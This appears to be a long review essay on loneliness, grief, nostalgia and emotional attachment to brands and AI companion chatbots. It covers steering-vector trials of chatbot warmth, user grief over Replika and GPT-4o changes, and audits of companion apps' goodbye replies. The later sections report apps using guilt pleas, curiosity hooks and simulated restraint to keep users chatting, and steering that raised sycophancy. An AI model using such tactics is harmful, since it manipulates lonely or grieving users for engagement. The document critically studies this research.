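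The 2024 result should carry the most weight, with some reservations. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls it a non-replication but notes that it tested only the correlation and did not try to make anyone lonely. Xiao and colleagues list further problems in *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*. Many scores were at the bottom of the scale, and measures meant to capture the same tendency barely agreed with one another. The gadgets were also the same ones used in 2008. If hardly anyone thinks an alarm clock has a mind, a study of alarm clocks is unlikely to show who is most inclined to think so. A chatbot that asks about someone's day is very different from an alarm clock, so neither the original finding nor the failure to replicate it settles how lonely people will respond to one.

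Attachment anxiety, a preoccupation with closeness combined with sensitivity to signs of rejection, may matter more than loneliness. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, it predicted humanlike ratings in Bartz's study better than loneliness did, while attachment avoidance, a discomfort with closeness, did not predict them. Participants who first wrote about someone they loved and trusted gave the gadgets fewer human traits than those who wrote about an acquaintance. Bartz and her co-authors worry that relying on objects could let lonely people put off making friends, which is riskier.

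Marketing researchers have studied bonds with brands more directly. In *The Ties That Bind* (2005), Matthew Thomson, Deborah MacInnis and C. Whan Park developed a questionnaire to measure emotional attachment to brands, and found that people who scored higher were more loyal and more willing to pay a premium. Vanitha Swaminathan and colleagues showed in *When Brand Personality Matters* (2009) that a brand's apparent personality, such as sincere or exciting, influenced anxiously attached consumers more than others. In *The Impact of Fear on Emotional Brand Attachment* (2014), Lea Dunn and JoAndrea Hoegg found that people who watched a frightening film with a product beside them felt closer to the brand afterwards, as if they had shared the experience with it. Sad films did not have this effect, so advertisers can't assume that any painful feeling will attach customers to a brand.

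The evidence that loneliness affects buying itself is mostly correlational. Rik Pieters followed more than 2,500 consumers over six years for *Bidirectional Dynamics of Materialism and Loneliness* (2013) and found that loneliness increased materialism more than the reverse. Lonely people came to rely more on possessions to relieve unhappiness and to measure success, and both attitudes were associated with greater loneliness later. Simply enjoying one's possessions was associated with less loneliness later. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) cites an earlier finding that lonelier older viewers of television shopping channels were more likely to form parasocial ties with the hosts. Such ties could cost viewers money because the hosts are paid to sell, but lonely people may also form them because they watch more television.

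### Nostalgia, money and memory

Nostalgia also seems to make people more willing to part with money, but for a different reason. *Nostalgia Weakens the Desire for Money* (Jannine Lasaleta, Constantine Sedikides and Kathleen Vohs, 2014) reports six experiments comparing people in a nostalgic frame of mind with people in a neutral one. Nostalgic participants were willing to pay more for products. They also parted with more money, though not more time, put less effort into earning money, and drew coins smaller. In the last two experiments, a sense of connection to other people accounted for the effect, which suggests that money matters less to people who feel they have others to rely on.

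One team ran all six experiments, and the size at which people draw a coin is only indirect evidence of how they manage a household budget. The finding about willingness to pay is the relevant one for advertisers because it implies that a nostalgic advertisement could make a price easier to accept, even if the product has no connection with the memory.

Nostalgia also benefits people. Xinyue Zhou and colleagues reported in *Counteracting Loneliness* (2008) that it made people feel more supported by others. In other experiments, Sedikides, Tim Wildschut and their collaborators found that it raises self-esteem, optimism and the sense that life has meaning. Chelsea Reid and colleagues found in *The Past as a Resource for the Bereaved* (2021) that greater nostalgia among bereaved people predicted a decline in some forms of distress over the following weeks.

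Those benefits are clearest when an experimenter asks someone to pick a nostalgic memory and write about it. In *Nostalgia and Well-Being in Daily Life* (2020), David Newman and colleagues asked people about their feelings during ordinary days and found that nostalgia tended to accompany lower well-being. People in the laboratory choose which memory to recall, and most choose a good one, whereas in daily life a song in the supermarket or an advertisement can bring back memories they didn't choose.

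Nostalgia may comfort people and make them less careful with money for the same reason, which is that it makes them feel connected. If so, an advertisement can have both effects on the same viewer, and her report of feeling better afterwards isn't evidence that she bought wisely.

Advertising can also interfere with the memories themselves. For *Make My Memory* (2002), Kathryn Braun, Rhiannon Ellis and Elizabeth Loftus showed students an advertisement for a Disney park that invited them to recall shaking hands with Mickey Mouse as children. Afterwards, these students were more confident that this had happened to them than students who had seen a different advertisement. Because the advertisement might only have revived real memories, the researchers ran a second experiment with one that described meeting Bugs Bunny. Confidence rose again, even though Bugs is a Warner Brothers character and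 could not have been at a Disney park.

People can grow more confident that something happened without vividly remembering it, and shaking hands with a cartoon rabbit is a minor event in anyone's life. Still, the students could not easily have protected themselves, because the advertisement supplied the evidence they would have used to check it. AI-made nostalgic advertisements and memorial chatbots carry the same risk.

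### Recognising a sales tactic

Consumers can defend themselves against these influences to some extent. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, 1994) is the standard account of how they do so. People draw on what they know about the subject and the persuader, and on what they have learned over the years about persuasion itself. When they realise that a remark is a tactic, its meaning changes for them. For example, a customer who sees a shop assistant's compliment on a coat as part of the selling starts to wonder what the assistant wants.

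People often resist when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. In *Guilt Appeals in Advertising* (1995), Robin Coulter and Mary Beth Pinto found that advertisements with strong guilt appeals made working mothers more angry than guilty. But Friestad and Wright didn't claim that people always resist persuasion they recognise. Someone may see that a charity chose a photograph to move her and still give because she thinks the cause is good.

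Using this knowledge also takes attention. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani showed in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000) that people with other things on their minds were less likely to suspect a salesperson's motives, unless those motives were obvious. A newly bereaved person has a great deal on her mind, so she may know how salespeople behave and still not think of it while choosing a coffin.

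The sadness experiments show a different gap in this defence. The participants who overpaid for highlighters had no tactic to recognise, because the film and the sale seemed unrelated. A seller who merely waits until a customer is sad gives her just as little to notice.

### From a sad film to a bereavement

The great strength of the film experiments is that they randomly assign who watches *The Champ*. People who spend heavily after a death may have inherited money, have a funeral to pay for, or have always spent heavily. Random assignment rules out these explanations for the experiments' results. Researchers can't randomly assign people to lose a husband, so studies of real mourners will always leave more doubt about causes.

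Almost everything else about the experiments differs from bereavement. Participants felt sad for a few minutes over a stranger's loss, then made one small purchase. Grief lasts far longer and includes more than sadness, the only feeling the sad clips were designed to produce. The other feelings may affect spending differently. Guilt might lead a son to overspend on a funeral, while numbness might keep him from looking at the brochure. Real losses also change what people can afford, sometimes drastically.

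Bereavement can make people more cautious with money. *Life Is Too Short?* (2023), by Clark Liu and colleagues, found that professional fund managers invested more cautiously after losing a close relative. These managers were experts handling other people's savings, so the result may not apply to bereaved people spending their own money, but the evidence does come from people who were actually bereaved.

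The most important difference is what is for sale. Lerner and colleagues chose highlighters because they have nothing to do with a boy's dead mentor, which let them test whether a feeling would affect an unrelated decision. A recording of a dead husband's voice is directly related to the grief of the woman buying it, and she may value it highly for reasons she would still hold after calm reflection. Some mourners would also do the opposite of what the experiment found. Sad participants accepted low prices for their highlighters, but plenty of widows would refuse any price for their husband's old jacket.

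## How strongly do people attach to chatbots, and does design cause it?

Attachment takes time to form, so in their UK trials Kirk and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot was designed to befriend people, and assigned the versions at random so that those prone to attachment could not choose the friendlier one.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

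Of the 3,534 adults in the trials, 2,028 signed up for four weeks of five-to-ten-minute conversations, and 1,506 had a single session. About 87% of the single-session group answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Everyone talked to Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify. It is far smaller than the leading systems. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half debated UK policy.

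Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector. A language model converts its input text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. Kirk and colleagues started with about 16,000 pairs of replies, one inviting a relationship and the other keeping its distance. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the inviting replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

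The model continues from *h* + λ*v*, where *h* is the activations, *v* is the vector, and λ sets the dose. Each participant got one of five doses, from −1 to +1. At zero, the model was unmodified Llama. At the warm end, it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed a personal interest in the user. At the cold end, it was formal and impersonal.

The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be friendly because users can override an instruction. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner halfway through, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

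The vector increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. On the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range of doses, but people with a warm version probably also got more agreement, so the results can't separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of agreement.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

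Participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, averaged over the four weeks.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference | The gap stayed stable |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
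| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |

Warmth therefore increased attachment, though by a modest six points out of 100. Average scores for sadness, feeling understood and relying on the chatbot were between 42 and 50, on scales from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so the typical participant didn't quite agree with such statements. People were much more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, scoring 68 on that measure. Warmth raised that score by 2.5 points.

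Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern using addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may enjoy gambling less over time while wanting to do it more. In the trial, warm versions lost much of their appeal as the novelty wore off, yet they left people sadder at the end of each week and 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

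The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and sadness had risen or fallen. Among 23% of them, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one produces one extra person in this group. The estimate falls to 11 people when the warm version discusses emotional topics and the cold one discusses policy.

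"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The sorting used only the direction of each change, so a slight loss of interest combined with slightly more sadness would qualify. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and an easy paid task. Losing the task may account for some of the rise that everyone shared, but it doesn't explain why sadness rose faster with warm versions.

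Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Commercial models may already be close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score replies from 100 systems released between 2023 and 2025. They found that relationship-seeking had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and that the median 2025 system matched a dose of +0.28. Developers who judge warmth by first impressions would overestimate how much people will like it a month later.

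### Saying goodbye to a server

Ratings of sadness may partly reflect what people think they ought to feel, so the trial also tested behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay.

About 44% chose to say goodbye. They had reported much more sadness than those who left without doing so (66 points against 36), which suggests that the two measures partly reflect the same thing. Politeness explains part of the 44%, since people also thank chatbots. But the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. People were not randomly assigned to the month-long or single-session trial, so this comparison is weaker than those between versions.

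The behavioural test gives less support to the idea that warmth causes attachment. People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but also fairly often to the coldest one, and on average the warm and cold versions didn't differ detectably in how often people said goodbye. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

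None of this measures whether attached people are easier to sell to. Kirk and colleagues ran weekly tasks in which the chatbot discussed moral dilemmas or donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, but they left the results for a separate paper. In a preliminary study, they asked 297 people how much they would pay, up to £30, for a month's access. The participants had only just met the chatbot, so their answers couldn't show whether attachment would make people pay more.

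### Does attachment do people any good?

Using a warm version of the chatbot for four weeks made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was almost exactly zero, and precise enough to rule out anything but a very small effect. Warm versions improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

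Topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed their feelings for a month ended with marginally worse emotional health than people who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy debaters had improved, while those who discussed their feelings had not changed. If that comparison is sound, the emotional conversations did not make people worse, but the time would have been better spent on something else.

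Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and three co-authors reported that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. De Freitas attributes this mainly to people feeling heard. The effect appeared on each day of a week-long study but did not build up over time. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion reported better well-being than students who weren't.

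These results are compatible with Kirk's, because the studies made different comparisons. De Freitas and his co-authors compared a companion with other ways of spending the time and measured loneliness immediately afterwards. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones and measured health after a month. A companion could comfort someone on a bad evening without making her life less lonely.

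*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Word games are a useful comparison because people return to them daily without believing that the games understand them. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. The researchers also predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games, and they followed up four weeks later to see which participants were still using either one.

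Human companions may still reduce loneliness more than chatbots do. In a study De Freitas discusses, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant. He notes that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

### Comfort and caregiving

Attachment theory offers an explanation of why a chatbot might have such effects. De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that other attachment figures have only in part. A companion app is always available, like a comfort blanket, and can reply like an understanding friend, even when a friend would be asleep.

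In interviews with 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked or talked to it every night before bed, much as people stay close to an attachment figure. ChatGPT users, by contrast, placed it below all their human relationships, including those with strangers.

In Kirk's results, the moderately warm version had the strongest effect, which suggests that adding more of these features doesn't always increase attachment. People may be put off when a machine claims too much inner life, or they may find its chatter tiring.

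De Freitas's more original proposal concerns caregiving. If a chatbot seems hurt when a user leaves, she gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone who needs her. He suggests that this could explain why some people neglect their friends. The usual explanation is that the app satisfies their need for company, but they may also be giving the app care that would otherwise go to their friends.

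He derives two predictions. The first is that making people more attached to a companion should strengthen the effect of its pleas to stay. The second is that feelings of responsibility or guilt towards the chatbot should help explain why some users see less of other people, even after accounting for how much comfort those users seek from it. Neither has been confirmed, though steering vectors could be used to test the first. A designer could also apply the theory by keeping a companion's reliable sympathy and removing its displays of distress.

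### When Replika changed

Separation distress is easiest to see when a company takes a companion away. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, after reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had reciprocated users' advances began to answer them with "let's change the subject." In March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version.

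*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts from Replika forums around the time of the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Because total posting also quadrupled, the more informative measure is their share of posts, which rose from roughly a quarter to 38%. There was no similar shift in the same weeks a year earlier or around a later Replika update. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad, and 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether.

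Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 but stayed under 1% of the total. The most upset users were presumably the most likely to post, so these figures don't measure how many users grieved.

To separate grief from annoyance, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, users rated their expected mourning at 64 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. They expected losing Replika to be no more disappointing than losing a favourite app or car. If they were only complaining about a product, the disappointment scores should have differed too.

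Two experiments tested whether changing an AI companion causes mourning. The first involved 320 users of companion apps. Those who imagined an update that turned their companion cold scored 51 on mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. An option to restore the original reduced the score to 39. In the second experiment, even an upgrade caused some mourning. Users who imagined that their companion could now talk to 8,000 people at once, and was in love with 600 of them, scored 40.

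These experiments establish cause and effect only for imagined losses, while the forum posts concern a real loss but lack random assignment. Each kind of evidence compensates reasonably well for the other's main weakness. Both suggest that users mourn a particular personality, which they can feel they have lost even when the app keeps its name, face and all its other functions.

### GPT-4o and the Chinese closures

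Some ChatGPT users also grieved, although ChatGPT is not a companion app. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users after a campaign under the hashtag #keep4o, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Early in 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also end outside developers' access to GPT-4o that February.

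*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who had named their companion Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reported crying all morning. Others in the same collection complained about weaker reasoning or uneven performance, which are ordinary reasons to want an old product back.

The campaign was also about more than grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted its posts by theme and found that 15% were about users' experiences with GPT-4o, 11% about the campaign's own activities, and 10% about users' rights and the governance of AI. In a later version of the Replika research, De Freitas and his co-authors compared the two events and found stronger signs of loss among Replika users. This is consistent with ChatGPT users reporting a weaker bond on average, although ChatGPT has so many users that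 even a small fraction is a large number of people.

The largest withdrawals so far were in China, where rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026. Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature that day. ByteDance's Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Doubao hosted more than eight million custom characters in May 2024.

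One of them was Scaramouche, a video game character. A postgraduate student in Kunming had at times talked to him for more than five hours a day, and she credited him with ending a spiral of self-doubt. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes people uploading their old conversations to other apps to revive a partner, and a campaign urging users to call the authorities.

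Trying to revive a lost chatbot companion can prolong the distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software, so when its replies changed, they believed the company had trapped or damaged someone who still existed. People who believed the loss was reversible kept trying to repair it. "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain," wrote one user, who repeatedly fed old conversations into a new system and watched the companion fail again.

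Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that users who considered the loss of their companion final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. But their summary of common patterns lists the same repeated attempts at repair among people who saw the companion as permanently dead. Their stronger finding is that users who chose to end the relationship themselves seemed to reach more closure. They recommend that companies design proper endings, which they say no major companion platform has yet done.

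### Could the threat of loss become a reason to pay?

A company that runs a companion chatbot can also shut it down, so it can charge users to avoid a loss that it could itself cause. For instance, it might reserve an old personality for subscribers, or warn a user whose payment has lapsed that her companion will soon forget her. Charging can be fair, since running old models and storing conversations costs money. It becomes suspect if the company creates the threat, or words it to sound like abandonment, to get attached users to pay.

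Some users would pay. A woman surnamed Chen built a Doubao character modelled on her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. When Doubao closed the feature, she paid to recreate him on another platform, but it never felt the same. She told Sixth Tone that she would "be very willing to pay" if Doubao brought the feature back. She also described her use as an addiction that kept her clinging to the past, so her willingness to pay is poor evidence that the purchase would be good for her.

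None of these cases shows a company deliberately using the threat of loss to sell. OpenAI came closest when it restored GPT-4o for paying users, which made a subscription the way to get a lost companion back. But it did so after a public backlash, and these accounts don't show that it withdrew the model to attract subscribers. Luka restored the old Replika based on when users had joined, and the Chinese companies were complying with a regulation.

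Replika's experience also suggests the tactic could backfire. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321 after the update, and participants in the experiments valued an altered companion less. A company would probably do better to keep the companion intact and make leaving feel like a loss. De Freitas and colleagues found that users who had invested more in a subscription mourned a changed companion more strongly. These users also had more money at stake, since Replika charged $19.99 for a month and $299.99 for lifetime access at the time of the study.

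### Who attaches most?

Randomized experiments have shown that a chatbot's design affects attachment, but the evidence about who is most susceptible is almost entirely correlational. In the Replika surveys, users who treated the companion as a romantic partner felt closer to it than those who treated it as a friend, and lifetime subscribers felt closer than monthly ones. A lifetime subscription might deepen the bond, or people who already feel close to the companion might be more likely to buy one.

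In the same surveys, users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but not closer than to a family member. This result came from 101 people recruited from Replika forums on Reddit. They also felt about as close to their colleagues as to the apps and brands they used, so they were not typical of the public.

Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how much they wanted someone to talk to before telling them which activity they would do. Those who wanted it more later attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika, and people who did that reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. The measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so a greater effect was not necessarily a worse one. The researchers suggest that wanting connection leads people to humanise the chatbot, which then affects their social lives. But they did not randomly vary either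 the wish or the humanising, and a third trait, such as a vivid imagination, could cause both.

People may also already be attached to the character or person a chatbot imitates. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, points out that Character.AI lets fans talk to fictional characters they already love, whereas new Replika users start with a companion they don't know. CarynAI, a chatbot copy of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, charged her followers a dollar a minute. In such cases, the chatbot company sells access to a parasocial bond that it did not create.

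Habits formed with one chatbot can carry over to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk once a week to a generic chatbot without companion features. By the third week, their view of it had begun to resemble their view of their own companion. This counts against explaining attachment by design alone, since a plain chatbot benefited from expectations users had formed with a different product. However, all the participants already used companions, so the study can't show how newcomers would respond.

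De Freitas expects two groups to be especially vulnerable to a companion that seems to need care: older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after, and adolescents, whose sensitivity to other people develops before their self-control. Both expectations are plausible, but Kirk and colleagues enrolled only adults, and their main results average over all ages, with no separate estimate for bereaved older people.

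## Do companion apps use attachment to stop people leaving?

Most people leave an app by closing it, so the software can't reply. A companion app can reply if the user says goodbye first, so De Freitas and colleagues began by checking whether people do. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 parting phrases, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in about 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008. The figure was about 12% for both Flourish and a companion from the team's earlier loneliness study.

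Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. Some of that rise may be an artefact of searching whole conversations, since longer ones offer more chances of a match. Still, a goodbye gives the company "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app", as De Freitas puts it in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

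### How six apps answered a goodbye

To find out how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, the researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It opened with a question or casual comment and exchanged four messages with the companion, followed by a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers recorded only the companion's reply to the goodbye. They used a fresh conversation or account each time so that the app could not draw on earlier chats. Two researchers then classified the replies separately and agreed on nearly all of them.

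They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The widely repeated figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish. Across all 1,200 replies, the share is about 31%. The working paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match its results. A revised abstract from April 2026 gives "over one-third".

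The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out (a curiosity hook) | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
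| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if nobody had said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Pleas of neglect, the tactic that most directly imitates attachment, made up about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

The most common tactic is a reply like "leaving already?" It is also the easiest to defend, because many hosts say the same thing at the door and few guests feel manipulated. Even if no reply of that kind counted as manipulative, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still would.

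The simulated user may have inflated the count a little. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, which played the user, to ask follow-up questions that would draw out detailed answers, but the user then left after only four exchanges. Surprise is a fairly natural response to such an abrupt exit. Someone who says goodnight after chatting for an hour might get a different reply.

Role-play is a bigger complication. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some characters on such platforms are meant to be possessive. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that Linky, a similar app, has a category called "Yandere" for obsessive and sometimes violent relationships. A user who chooses a jealous character and reads that he has grabbed her arm may be getting the story she wanted. The audit can't distinguish such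 cases from a company's attempt to keep her in the app. This explanation works less well for Replika, which markets its single companion as one "who cares".

### What kept people talking

To test whether the manipulative replies found in the audit keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion named Jessie on GPT-4 and paid people $3 each to chat with it for 15 minutes. Each of the 1,161 participants then had to choose one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie replied at random with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. The researchers didn't test ignoring the goodbye. Participants could press a prominent button to end the conversation or go on chatting for up to ten more minutes. They later received a small bonus for any extra time, but didn't know about it when they made that choice.

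These are the averages for what people did after Jessie's reply:

| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies did better than the neutral one on every measure. The curiosity hook, a promise of "one more thing", was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation, and the plea of neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") was the least effective of the five.

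De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who got the neutral goodbye sent very few messages, fewer than one for every four people. The hook kept people 82 seconds longer than the neutral reply, and the plea kept them 26 seconds longer. The standard deviation for the hook was 109 seconds, more than the average, so many participants probably left quickly while a few stayed for several minutes.

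The neutral reply, "Goodbye and take care", closes the conversation, whereas "one more thing" calls for an answer. The experiment had no reply that left the conversation open without emotional pull, such as asking whether to save the chat. It's therefore hard to say how much of the 82 seconds came from fear of missing out and how much from the habit of answering when someone hasn't finished.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

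Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and interested in continuing they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case a feeling. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the hook. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick complaint. Neither guilt nor the expectation of enjoying more conversation explained any of the effects.

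These results are less secure than the averages in the table. The researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, and participants described their feelings only after the conversation ended. Someone who stayed for five minutes might have inferred from staying that she had been curious.

The researchers classified 250 conversations, 50 for each manipulative reply, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. After the hook, every participant showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say. After the plea of neglect, only 2% did. A fifth pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". But 54% replied politely. One participant reassured Jessie with "You have been more than enough", and another responded to the restraint message by offering to come back after eight that evening.

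Across all five replies, 75% of these participants repeated that they were leaving, so much of what the study counts as engagement was people saying goodbye again. That engagement may be enough for a company that sells advertising, but it is a much weaker effect than persuading people to change their minds.

Participants were polite even though they knew that Jessie was an AI. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says that very few users mistake a chatbot for a person, but that knowing the difference doesn't change how their brains respond.

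The enjoyment result doesn't by itself show that the replies were manipulative. De Freitas and colleagues argue that it does, because people stayed without expecting to have fun. But people also finish a worrying letter without enjoying it, and curiosity is a good reason to stay if there is something worth hearing. The app, however, may have nothing to say. If the software promises "one more thing" and invents it only when the user asks, it has led her to expect something that didn't exist. Under Noggle's account, creating that false expectation is the fault, whether or not she enjoys the answer.

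### Would guilt work on someone who is attached?

These results offer little support for the idea that attachment keeps people on companion apps. The most needy message worked worst, and guilt played no detectable part. But the participants had no bond with Jessie, which they had met 15 minutes earlier in a paid experiment and would never need to speak to again. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter in such a short relationship, because people mostly feel guilt towards those they are close to.

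A follow-up with 1,160 Americans tested whether a longer conversation makes people easier to keep from leaving. Participants chatted for five or 15 minutes, then received either the neutral goodbye or the curiosity hook. The hook again kept people chatting, and the length of the conversation made no detectable difference. Curiosity was about 68 out of 100 with the hook, compared with about 51 with the neutral goodbye, while expected enjoyment was about 57 with either reply.

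This supports De Freitas's warning in the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune, since five minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot was enough. But a relationship could still matter, because ten extra minutes is tiny beside the months that some Replika users spend with a companion, and the follow-up tested only the hook, which depends least on closeness. A plea of neglect could affect a long-term user quite differently. The UK trials found that warm chatbots left people sadder when contact ended, so long-term users have more to lose by leaving.

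*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) concludes that chatbots exploit attachment and guilt to keep users, by simulating investment in the relationship. That is plausible for heavy users, but a study that describes addiction can't show how many of them would have left sooner after a neutral goodbye. Researchers could test this directly by randomly varying the chatbot's goodbye among people who have used the same companion for months. De Freitas and colleagues call for long-term studies in natural settings and for research on adolescents.

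### The tactic that users forgive

Manipulative goodbyes can also drive customers away. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using an app called Companiona, then showed them a goodbye and one reply. On a 100-point scale, the intention to stop using the app averaged 74 after physical restraint, 70 after the plea of neglect and 60 after pressure to respond, compared with 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the curiosity hook. Willingness to criticise the app to others followed much the same pattern. Participants were also more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued after restraint (37) or the plea (31) than after the neutral reply (17).

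Some participants in the earlier experiment had reacted just as badly without being prompted. One posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it with former partners.

The hook did no detectable harm on any of these measures. Readers in De Freitas's study rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't hold that against the company. This seems to differ slightly from what De Freitas told Karpas, that people aren't very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. The comparison may also have made the hook look better, because the neutral reply this time was a curt "Okay. That's all for now".

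If these ratings predict what real customers do, a company worried about its reputation would stop using pleas but continue using hooks. De Freitas advised in the Gazette that such companies should reconsider these tactics or at least consider "only using some of them rather than others". Selective use could do little for users, because the replies most likely to disappear are the ones they already resist.

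Recognizing manipulation offers some protection. According to the revised abstract, people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay in a conversation out of curiosity, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. The same team ran all the experiments, including the follow-up on conversation length that replicated the hook's effect. De Freitas was still presenting the research in August 2026, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

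### Did anyone design these replies?

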